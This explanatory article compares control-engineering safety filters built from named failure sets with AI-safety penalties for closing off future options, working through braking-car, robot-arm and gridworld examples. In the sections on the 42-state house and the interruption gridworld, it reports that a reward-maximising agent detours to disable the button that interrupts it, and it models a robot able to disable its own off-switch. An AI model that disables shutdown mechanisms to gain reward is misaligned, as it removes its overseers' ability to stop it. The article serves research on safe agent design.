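# Listing unsafe states or preserving options: two ways to keep AI agents from causing harm

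## The two approaches and what separates them

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It may steer a car, carry boxes across a warehouse or delete infected files from a computer. Such an agent can do damage while pursuing exactly the goal its designer gave it, and researchers have developed two broad ways of preventing this. In control engineering, the field behind autopilots and robot arms, the designer lists the states that the machine must never enter and then computes which actions lead there. For cases where nobody can write such a list, AI safety researchers have worked on an alternative in which the agent loses reward whenever it closes off future possibilities, whatever those possibilities are. The two approaches share much of their mathematics and vocabulary, but some terms mean different things in each.

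### States, actions and rewards

Both approaches can use a model in which time passes in steps. Control engineers often use continuous time instead, which changes the equations more than the ideas. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and whether the vase next to it is whole. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state. After each action, the world passes to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to states and actions to express the task. Together these make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a *policy* from the rewards it collects. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

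The *value function* of a policy π gives, for each state s, the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best value that any policy achieves from a state measures how well placed the agent is to achieve a given goal. Option-preserving methods depend on being able to calculate this value for any goal, including ones the agent doesn't have. For example, we can calculate how well placed a box-carrying robot is to water the plants.

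A change is *irreversible* if no policy can restore the earlier state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment "ergodic" if the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually recover from every mistake. They note that algorithms for exploring unknown environments routinely assume ergodicity, but that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much.

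### What a reward function leaves out

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over. Its reasoning is sound, because it earns the same reward whether or not the vase breaks, so even a slightly faster route is worth taking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used this case to introduce the problem of side effects, which are changes to the world that the task does not require and the reward function does not account for.

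A designer who anticipates that an agent might break a vase can penalise it for doing so. But the agent could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They also suggested that unplanned changes are probably bad on average, because the existing state of things may reflect what people want. This is plausible for a tidy office, but the argument is weaker when the existing state is already bad, such as when the office is on fire.

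*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into two parts, which helps explain why designers leave so much out. One part concerns the task, which designers think about and mostly get right because it is what they build the agent for. The other part concerns how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task, and it would have to cover everything else that could happen. On this account, a penalty for large changes is a rough substitute for the second part, which nobody managed to write.

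In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested a small version of the problem. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can no longer move it, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points for a box in a corner. Leike and colleagues ran two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on this and similar grids. Both became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling the problem, and without one, a more competent learner would only find the short route sooner.

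### Naming failures or counting losses

Control engineers were working on a related problem well before anyone wrote about AI side effects. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) gave their approach much of its modern form. In one of its examples, the *failure set* contains every state in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. An algorithm works backwards from this set to find the *doomed set*, which contains every state in which even the best steering by one aircraft can't keep the two apart if the other makes the worst possible moves. The doomed set stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it. A *safety filter* can then let the pilot or autopilot act freely, replacing an action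 only if it would lead into the doomed set.

Two decades later the division of labour is the same. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, start from a set of permitted states that encodes whatever the designer wants, such as avoiding collisions, keeping to a lane or respecting a speed limit, and treat everything outside it as the failure set. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, extend the method to a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of sweets. Spilling is easy to recognise in a picture but very hard to write as an equation, so they use a classifier trained on images of safe and unsafe situations instead. Someone still has to decide which images count as unsafe. The aircraft example makes this decision look a little too easy, because a regulator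 had already defined failure, including the distance in miles.

To limit side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for changing its environment. Their simplest version bases the penalty on the distance between the present state and the initial one, but they noted that such an agent would also resist changes made by nature or other people. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have resulted had the agent stayed passive. The penalty still depends heavily on how one describes a state and measures distance. For example, a spinning fan may count as a constant part of the room or as something that is always changing.

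Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure change by what the agent can still bring about afterwards. Breaking a vase puts every state with a whole vase out of reach, while moving a chair puts almost nothing out of reach because the agent can move it back. Their penalty, *relative reachability*, averages these losses over all states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure the agent's lost ability to pursue other goals, and they give the plainest argument for doing without a list. Designers make mistakes in reward functions and correct them later, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal needed. An agent that keeps many goals attainable will often keep the right one attainable too, even though nobody knows yet which one that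 is. The argument holds only if actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin others, as spilling paint ruins every goal that requires a clean floor.

Krakovna and colleagues write that a constraint "works well if we know exactly what the agent must avoid", but they find constraints too inflexible as a general criterion for side effects. They give the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. If the robot must never make its starting state unreachable, it can never break an egg, however large the reward for the omelette.

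### What to specify and how to enforce it

The omelette example conflates two questions. Its constraint forbids losing options in general and names no specific harm. If a designer listed broken vases as failures but not broken eggs, the agent could make an omelette but not break a vase. The example is therefore an argument against absolutely prohibiting any loss of options, but not against listing specific harms.

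A designer makes two separate choices: whether to specify particular harms to avoid or options in general to preserve, and how to enforce that specification. A hard constraint rules out actions no matter how much reward they would bring, whereas a penalty reduces the reward for taking them. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, show that the two choices are independent by enforcing a single constraint at three strengths. The system can be required to satisfy it always, required to satisfy it with at least a chosen probability, or only penalized for each violation. Practitioners often mix the strengths, setting hard limits on what the motors may do and soft limits on where the robot may go.

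A constraint can also protect an agent's options. Moldovan and Abbeel restrict an exploring agent to policies that keep it able to return to its home state with a probability that the user sets. A robot helicopter learning to fly under this rule can explore freely as long as it could still land safely, with the required probability, whenever someone ends the experiment. Moldovan and Abbeel argue against defining safety through a set of safe states. In their small counterexample, a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same action there, but they differ in what they do over the whole run, including how often they return to a risky state.

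*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea using learned estimates. The agent learns a second policy for returning to the start, and this reset policy vetoes any action it is estimated to be unable to undo. The aim was to avoid a growing list of rules and exceptions, such as that a robot should not hit itself except when clapping. In a small gridworld, a stricter veto cut the number of human interventions needed by 78% without increasing the time taken to solve the task. A veto always blocks the action, but it relies on an estimate, and an imperfect reset policy can miss a dangerous state early in training.

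| | Hard constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Named harms** | Mitchell and colleagues: an aircraft must stay out of every state from which it can no longer keep its distance | Amodei and colleagues: a robot loses reward for knocking over the vase |
| **Options in general** | Moldovan and Abbeel: an explorer may use only policies that leave a way home | Krakovna and colleagues: a robot loses reward according to how much it has put out of reach |

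A control engineer's list of unsafe states and a penalty for losing options are in opposite corners of this table because they differ in both what the designer specifies and how firmly the method enforces it. Either difference may explain why the two methods behave differently, so it is worth checking which one does. Only hard constraints offer guarantees, and Brunke and colleagues observe that even these depend on the assumptions in the formal problem. Under a penalty, an agent will still cause harm if the reward is large enough. A penalty that lets a robot break eggs for an omelette will also let it break the vase for a sufficiently valuable delivery.

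### Two meanings of reachability

Control papers on safety usually treat reachability as something to prevent. They compute the reachability of a set of failure states so that engineers can keep the machine where it is able to avoid them. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes this convention and notes that the same framework allows other specifications. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, includes one such alternative, which is to compute the states from which a system can reach a target while respecting constraints along the way. The side-effects literature instead treats reachability as something to preserve and counts its loss as the damage.

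The wording also obscures a difference in logic. For Krakovna and colleagues, a state is reachable if *some* policy leads there. By contrast, a state belongs to the doomed set if *every* policy ends in failure under the worst conditions the environment can produce. The bottom of a staircase is reachable for a robot at the top, since it could throw itself down, but the robot is doomed only once it has lost its balance beyond recovery.

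### A house with 42 states

A small example lets us count what each method protects. A robot is in one of the ten cells of a house. The house also contains a vase, which is intact or broken, and the robot's off-switch, which is working or disabled. Ten positions, two conditions of the vase and two of the switch make 40 states. Two more states, "fallen down the stairs" and "switched off", bring the total to 42. Once the robot is in either of these, it stays there, and the model stops tracking the vase and the switch.

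The robot can walk between any two cells in either direction. Breaking the vase or disabling the switch is permanent. While the switch works, a person or the robot can press it, which puts the robot in the "switched off" state. Stairs lead down from one of the cells, and the robot can fall there whatever the condition of the vase and the switch. The robot's task is to cross the house. The shortest route goes through the vase, and a longer one goes around it.

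The switch has a precedent in one of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, where the agent must pass through a cell that interrupts it half the time. A button off the direct path disables the interruption, and the policy with the highest reward takes a detour to press it. In the house, the robot's owner may have good reason to switch it off, whereas a fall down the stairs is an accident. But the robot can't get anywhere after being switched off or after falling, so a measure based only on what the robot can still reach treats the two alike.

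## Computing safety from a named failure set

The robot in the house can stop in any cell, so it avoids the stairs by not stepping onto them. A moving vehicle can't stop at once, so to keep it out of a failure set, a controller must also avoid the states from which the vehicle can no longer stop or swerve in time. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, the method behind the aircraft example of Mitchell and colleagues, computes those states from the failure set and a model of how the vehicle moves. It is named after the differential equation that engineers solve in continuous time. With discrete time steps, the method needs little more than repeated comparisons of numbers.

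### From a failure set to a value for every state

The designer first describes the failure set F with a *margin function* g, which assigns each state a number that is negative inside F and zero or positive outside it. For collisions, the usual margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a car-racing simulator, where F contains the states in which the car has left the track or is touching another car.

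The margin describes only the present moment. To take the future into account, pick a state x and a policy, follow the policy forever, and note the smallest margin that occurs along the way. The *safety value* V(x) is the best result that any policy can achieve on this test:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(x_t)$$

An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so high rewards can make up for low ones. The safety value depends only on the worst moment in a run, so a single step inside F makes it negative.

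Nobody has to try out every policy to find V, because it satisfies a recursion. If f(x,u) is the state that follows x after action u, then

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u)) \,\right\}$$

The worst moment of a run comes either now or later. If it comes now, the value is the present margin. If it comes later, the value is the highest value among the next states that the available actions lead to. A computer starts with V equal to g everywhere and repeatedly applies this rule to all states until the values stop changing. The doomed set is then all states where V is negative. It includes F, since V never exceeds g.

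### A braking car

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* illustrates the calculation with a vehicle that drives straight at a wall. The only named failure is hitting the wall, and the margin is the distance p to it. A vehicle with speed v and maximum braking a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so while it approaches the wall its safety value is

$$V(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

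A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, so at this speed every state closer than 40 metres to the wall is doomed. At 60 metres the value is 20, because the car can still stop 20 metres short. At 30 metres the value is −10. The car hasn't touched anything yet, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

The recursion arrives at the same distances without the formula. Suppose the controller chooses a braking force once per second. Under full braking from 20 m/s, the car covers 17.5 metres in the first second, then 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5. Each pass of the recursion adds one more second of warning:

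| Passes of the recursion | Doomed distance at 20 m/s | Doomed distance at 10 m/s | Doomed distance at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 17.5 m | 7.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 10 m | 2.5 m |
| 3 | 37.5 m | 10 m | 2.5 m |
| 4 | 40 m | 10 m | 2.5 m |
| 5 | 40 m | 10 m | 2.5 m |

At these speeds, nothing changes after the fourth pass, so the calculation has *converged*. An engineer who stopped after two passes would wrongly count a car at 35 metres and 20 m/s as safe.

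The designer specified only the crash, and the calculation produced the right warning distance for every speed. It would also work for a car that can steer and has several obstacles around it, where no simple formula exists. The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't have to list every situation that leads to a crash, which would be hopeless.

### Playing against the worst disturbance

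Real brakes don't always deliver 5 m/s². Engineers handle this by imagining an opponent who picks a disturbance d at every step, within fixed bounds, and tries to make the margin as small as possible. The recursion becomes

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ V(f(x,u,d)) \,\right\}$$

The opponent picks d after seeing the action u, so it can react to the controller's current action but can't anticipate later ones. Letting the opponent choose second is a deliberately cautious assumption. A controller that stays safe against such an opponent also stays safe against any opponent that knows less, and against random disturbances within the same bounds.

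Suppose wet patches can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case the whole road is wet, the car brakes at 4 m/s², and the doomed distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 to 50 metres. A car at 45 metres now counts as doomed, although on a dry road it would stop with 5 metres to spare. When the model includes disturbances, a doomed state is one where the controller can no longer rule out failure, and many cars in such states would stop in time.

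Wide bounds on disturbances make the doomed set large. If a robot in a dense crowd allows for the worst movement every pedestrian could make, it may have no permitted way forward, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The designer therefore has to choose how bad a disturbance to prepare for, as well as what to list as a failure.

### Filtering a driver's actions

Once V is known, it is easy to build a safety filter that steps in when V falls to zero and applies the action with the best safety value. Oh and colleagues call this a last-resort filter. In the braking example, the driver may hold 20 m/s until the car is 40 metres from the wall, and then the filter brakes with full force. This gives the driver as much freedom as safety allows, but the intervention is abrupt.

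Oh and colleagues wanted a filter that people would tolerate in a racing car. They borrowed an idea from *control barrier functions*, another family of safety methods, and limited how fast the value may fall:

$$V(\text{next}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,V(\text{now}), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

With α = 0.1, a car whose value is 20 must still have a value of at least 18 after the next step. Among the actions that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one closest to the driver's, so it starts correcting gently well before the last moment. Oh and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people in the simulator *Assetto Corsa*. It improved safety and satisfaction compared with unassisted driving. Compared with a conventional filter, it was at least as robust, and drivers felt more comfortable and more in control.

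### What the guarantee depends on

If V is zero or positive in some state, the recursion implies that some action will keep it zero or positive in the next state, whatever the opponent does within the bounds. The filter can choose such an action at every step, which keeps the system safe indefinitely. This guarantee fails if the model f is wrong, a disturbance exceeds its bounds, V hasn't converged, or F omits a state the designer would have wanted to avoid. Unlike the other errors, an omission from F can let the robot do damage even when the calculation is perfect.

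Timing can also break the guarantee. The continuous-time theory assumes that a filter reacts the instant V reaches zero, but real controllers update at intervals, and a robot can enter the doomed set between updates. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, measured the effect on a simulated wheeled robot that drove at 0.3 m/s past four round obstacles. The task controller ignored the obstacles, so only the filter could prevent collisions. Borquez gave the filter an exact model and the robot's exact position to isolate the effect of timing as far as possible. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs at each interval avoided collisions.

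Borquez then enlarged the region in which the filter intervenes to include every state from which the robot could enter the doomed set within one interval if the task controller made the worst possible moves. The number of safe runs rose to 67 out of 100 at the shortest interval and to between 82 and 86 at the longer ones. Borquez also proves that the enlarged region prevents every failure if the emergency controller can steer continuously once it takes over. The simulated robot couldn't do that, and Borquez concedes that the guarantee no longer holds.

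These collisions were mostly shallow. At the shortest interval, the median run that failed under the original filter went 15.7 millimetres into the obstacle region. The grid used to calculate V had points 2 centimetres apart, so some of the failures may come from the grid rather than the timing. Either way, a filter with an exact model of the robot failed in about nine runs out of ten because of its computer implementation.

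### The cost of a grid

Borquez's robot has only three state variables, two for position and one for heading. The grid has 101, 281 and 181 values for them, or about 5.1 million points. Each additional variable multiplies this number, so three more with 100 values each would raise it to about 5 trillion.

Grid methods are practical only up to five or six state variables, according to the navigation dissertation. Even small problems take seconds to minutes to solve, and each solution applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. A delivery robot that detects a new obstacle would need a new solution before it could rely on its filter again. Researchers have therefore turned to neural networks that are trained in advance and can then estimate V quickly.

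The racing filter of Oh and colleagues works this way. Their network estimates a value Q(x,u) for each state x and action u, so the filter can compare actions without equations for the car's motion. The network learns these values through interaction with the simulator. Oh and colleagues report that other learned filters have handled systems with tens and even hundreds of state variables.

The safety proof doesn't apply to an estimate, because it requires the recursion to hold exactly in every state. A small error near V = 0 can make a doomed state look safe. The dissertation says a learned safety function "is not automatically a certificate". Low error on test states doesn't prove safety either, because the network may be wrong between them.

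The network's design can preserve part of the guarantee. Since V never exceeds the margin g, the dissertation computes g directly from the obstacles the robot has detected and trains the network only to estimate how much to subtract from it. Because the subtracted amount can't be negative, the resulting estimate never labels a detected obstacle as safe, however poor the training. In the braking example, such a network could still get the 40 metres wrong, but it couldn't label the wall as safe. The guarantee thus covers the failure set but not the rest of the doomed set, where the early warnings are. The dissertation also generates training data by searching over extreme control inputs instead of using a grid, which extends the approach to systems with up to 13 state variables.

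### Measuring how far to trust a learned filter

Another response is to accept that the estimate will sometimes be wrong and measure how wrong. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this with *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. The paper tests the method on a simulated highway with ten state variables, where a car has to overtake the vehicle ahead while another drives towards it on the other side of the road. The task controller ignores both vehicles, and without a safety filter the car hits one of them or leaves the road in 23 of 50 runs.

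Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks, changing only the random starting weights. Each network learned an emergency policy alongside its value estimates. To calibrate a network, they ran its emergency policy from 10,000 states, each taken from a different simulated run, and compared the value the policy achieved with the value the network had predicted. For a tolerated error rate of 6%, they chose a correction large enough to cover the overestimates in about 94% of these states. The filter subtracts this correction from every prediction and switches to the emergency policy when the corrected value for the next state is zero or less.

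They also combined the five networks into an *ensemble*, which takes over from the task controller only when all five corrected predictions are zero or less. It then follows the emergency policy of the network with the highest prediction. One version chooses a network again at every step, while the other keeps the same policy until the danger has passed.

| Filter | Correction | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
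|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Ensemble, new choice at every step | – | 2 |
| Ensemble, choice kept until the danger passes | – | 3 |

Every filter helped, but the ensemble didn't beat the best single network. The difference between one violation and two in 50 runs is too small to rank them. The ensemble does protect against picking the wrong network, since networks 2 and 3 differed only by chance before training.

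The corrections are more informative than the ensemble. The networks that needed larger corrections also had more violations, in exactly the same order. Calibration therefore identified the unreliable networks but didn't repair them. Tabbara and colleagues think network 2 did so badly partly because its large correction made the filter switch too early, when the car was still far from danger. The emergency policy had been trained on few such states and sometimes behaved unpredictably in them. So a more cautious threshold isn't always safer when the emergency policy is itself learned.

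The 94% figure applies to a single prediction, not to a whole run of up to 200 steps. It also assumes that the states the car meets in use are statistically interchangeable with the calibration states, and Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that changing the switching threshold can violate this assumption.

To assess whole runs, they start the finished system from N random initial states and count the number of runs, k, that enter the failure set. The probability that a new run stays safe then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Two failures in 50 runs would give a mean of 48/51, or about 94%, with a 5% chance that the true probability is below roughly 88%. Fifty runs without a failure would give a mean of 50/51, or about 98%. To support a claim of one failure in a million runs, an engineer would need about a million runs without a failure, all starting from the conditions the system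 will meet in use. In Brunke and colleagues' terms, moving from a grid to a network turns a constraint that always holds into one that holds with some probability.

### Enforcing a named constraint with a penalty

A designer can skip the filter and put the failure set into the reward function instead. The agent collects its usual rewards but loses p points if it ever enters F. A large enough reward normally outweighs such a penalty, but *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that a finite penalty can enforce the constraint completely when rewards are bounded.

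If actions have no random effects and every doomed state leads to failure within some maximum time T, there is a threshold p\* such that, for any penalty p above it, every optimal policy avoids F whenever that is still possible. These policies also collect as much reward as the best policy under a hard constraint. A policy that stays out of F never incurs the penalty, so raising p doesn't change its score. It does lower the value of every doomed state, until leaving the safe region is always the worse choice.

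One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses one point per second while it drives along the shelf, but gains one point per second while it falls off, until it breaks on the ground. It stops losing points once it reaches the far end of the shelf. The reward is absurd on purpose, since it tempts the robot to jump. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discount that shrinks future rewards by a factor of e every second, the threshold is

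$$p^{*} \approx 1.993\,e^{T} - 1$$

where T is the duration of the fall in seconds. The penalty has to exceed about 4.4 for a one-second fall, 39 for three seconds and 295 for five. It grows this fast because the discount shrinks the distant penalty, while the rewards for falling arrive immediately. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one failure leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

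The threshold also depends on how well the other rewards fit the task. In a second example, a satellite must neither crash into a planet nor drift out of radio range. When the agent earned a reward only for reaching the target state, any positive penalty was enough. A cruder reward of one point per step for being near the right height, regardless of speed, required a penalty of 111. A reward that discouraged high speeds instead required 136. Massiani and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient penalty, but its inputs, such as the longest time to failure and the lowest value of any safe state, are often hard to obtain.

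Penalties work less well when the designer is willing to accept some risk. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or take a profitable action that leads to failure, and suppose that the designer will tolerate the profitable action one time in ten. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both choices are worth the same and the agent may take the action with any frequency, so no penalty reliably produces a rate of one in ten. Massiani and colleagues also expect penalties to harm performance on the task when chance makes failure impossible to rule out. It is an open question whether the theorem holds when a neural network approximates the value function, as it does in most modern agents.

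In theory, then, a penalty can enforce a named constraint as strictly as a filter can. But the theorem depends on the agent being able to act without incurring a penalty. A car can complete almost any journey without hitting a wall, so its designer can make the penalty for hitting one as large as necessary. If a robot is penalized for every lost option, its designer has to limit the penalty, because making an omelette means breaking eggs, and a large enough penalty would stop the robot from making one.

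## Where the list of failures comes from and what it misses

A safety filter and a large enough penalty both take the failure set F as given. An expert can write F down, an algorithm can infer it from how people behave, a user can add to it by speaking, or a classifier can learn it from labelled pictures.

### Writing it by hand

*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot arm that picks up a box and hands it to a second arm. The two failures on its list are the box slipping out of a gripper and a motor being too weak for a heavy box. Each failure has a score that approaches 1 as the failure gets closer. The slipping score is roughly the sideways force at the grip divided by the most that friction can withstand. The robot doesn't know the box's weight or how slippery it is, so the method simulates the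 whole handover once with typical values, then repeats only the riskiest moments with 2,304 combinations of weight and friction.

Such a list is precise and easy to inspect, but even a simple entry soon needs exceptions. A box may have to slide a little while a gripper takes hold of it, so Johansson and colleagues set the slipping score to zero while the first arm is gripping the box on the table and while both arms are holding it. The second exception turns off the check during the handover, when a poor grip could matter a great deal. The list also doesn't cover what the box might hit.

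### Inferring it from what people avoid

A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) try to learn such rules from people who already follow them. Their method, *inverse constraint learning*, looks for rewarding behaviour that people could have chosen but didn't. In the house with 42 states, if someone in a hurry still walks around the vase, that is evidence that something is wrong with the direct route.

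*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the algorithm's two alternating steps. The first trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint. The second trains a classifier to tell the states this policy visits from the states in the demonstrations, and the classifier becomes the next guess. In the house, the first policy would send the agent straight through the vase. The classifier would mark the states along that route as unsafe, and the next policy would send the agent around the vase.

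People have to supply both the demonstrations and a reward function that describes their goals. If someone walks around the vase to look out of the window, and the reward function leaves out that goal, the algorithm will wrongly infer a prohibition. The demonstrations also provide no evidence about the off-switch. Disabling it wouldn't have made the crossing any faster, so people gave up no reward by leaving it alone, and the algorithm has no reason to infer that disabling it is prohibited.

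Even good demonstrations may not show exactly which states are unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells that fits the evidence. Every cell on a demonstrated route must be safe, and every better route that people avoided must contain at least one unsafe cell, but the evidence may not settle which one. Kim and colleagues found that algorithms tend to forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do, which can make a robot useless. They use demonstrations of many different tasks to narrow down the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that other methods pick the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. That constraint may leave out real dangers.

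*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions this procedure recovers the doomed set, not the failure set. A driver who never hits a wall is also never 30 metres from it, moving towards it at 20 m/s, with brakes that need 40 metres to stop the car. Both situations are missing from the safe demonstrations, so adding more of them would not help the procedure distinguish the two. The proof assumes that the demonstrations cover every state outside the doomed set, since the classifier would otherwise mark unvisited safe states as unsafe too.

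Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They trained driving policies that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran the algorithm for an agile car and a sluggish one. For comparison, they computed the true doomed sets on a grid of eight million points. The learned constraint resembled the doomed set for both cars, with errors where the demonstrations were sparse. The agile car's doomed set was hardly larger than the obstacle. Earlier researchers mostly used agile systems, which is probably why they thought they were learning the failure set.

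This result is useful when an engineer wants a doomed set without first defining failure. But the learned set fits only the machine in the demonstrations. If the demonstrators' cars brake at 5 m/s², a car with brakes twice as strong will keep 40 metres away at 20 m/s, although it needs only 20 metres. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres, so a filter that uses the learned boundary directly will brake too late. The engineer has to treat the learned set as a failure set and run the recursion again with the weaker brakes.

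Qadri and colleagues expect this second calculation to make the weaker car overcautious. That seems mistaken if the stronger car can do everything the weaker one can, because any manoeuvre that keeps the weaker car safe would also keep the stronger one safe, and so would never enter the stronger car's doomed set. In the braking example, the second calculation gives exactly 50 metres.

Collecting the data can also be dangerous. Many algorithms that work without equations for the robot's motion have to explore, and may violate the constraint they are meant to learn. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids this by learning a model of the motion from safe demonstrations alone. The algorithm uses the model to generate trajectories close to the demonstrated ones that would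 have earned more reward, and treats these as violations. The method depends heavily on the demonstrators having acted almost optimally.

### Adding to it by speaking

Some failures depend on the owner's preferences. A robot can drive over an expensive rug, for example, but the owner may not want it to. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a person to tell the robot this while it is moving. The robot starts with a failure set based on its map of walls and furniture. When the person says "Don't drive over the rug", a vision-language model, which matches words to parts of a picture, draws a box around the rug in the camera image. The software projects the box onto the floor, adds that area to F and updates V. It starts from the old values of V to save time, since a new obstacle usually changes V only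 nearby.

Santos and colleagues compared robots with and without the spoken instruction, and with and without a safety filter. The robot had to avoid an exercise area in one simulated home and an expensive rug in another. Only the robot with both the instruction and the filter avoided these areas. The instructed robot without a filter collided with something in the first home and drove over the rug in the second. A test with a real robot, which had to avoid an area behind caution tape, gave the same result. The robot with both the instruction and the filter took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 for a robot that drove through the tape. Santos and colleagues report whether each robot stayed out, but not how often, so these experiments demonstrate the method without measuring its reliability.

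The size of the new failure area depended on how the person worded the instruction. It was 0.83 times the true size when the person mentioned the floor mat and weights, but 4.04 times the true size, covering most of the room, when the person mentioned an "exercise station". Timing also mattered, because the update took three seconds in the simulated exercise area. When the instruction came 12 seconds into the drive, the robot could no longer avoid the area completely and could only try to leave it quickly. The method also relies on the owner noticing where the robot is going.

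### Recognising failures in pictures

Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm, which must not spill sweets, needs more data but no instructions during use. The researchers recorded the arm and an open bag of Skittles 1,300 times. The arm moved at random in 1,000 recordings, lifted the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. People then labelled the images that showed a spill.

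These labels identify only spills that have already happened. To predict spills before they happen, Nakamura and colleagues train a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. They then build a *latent safety filter* by applying the usual recursion to latent states, with the classifier's output as the margin. In one simulated failure, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over. The filter had already marked the situation as doomed at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

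The blocks come from a task in which a robot has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not topple them. The task policy had trained with a penalty for toppling and still did it often. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, which estimates the risk of a future failure and intervenes when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Each version started from the same 50 arrangements of blocks:

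| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had 10 failures in 50 attempts, so it was hardly safer than the strict version of SQRL, which had 11. Its advantage is that the robot still finished the task. That failure rate would be unacceptable for any task with more at stake than toy blocks.

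On the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only a single sweet fell out. The filter also worked with differently coloured Skittles bags and a black tablecloth, but it didn't prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original ones, but the world model wrongly predicted how they would move.

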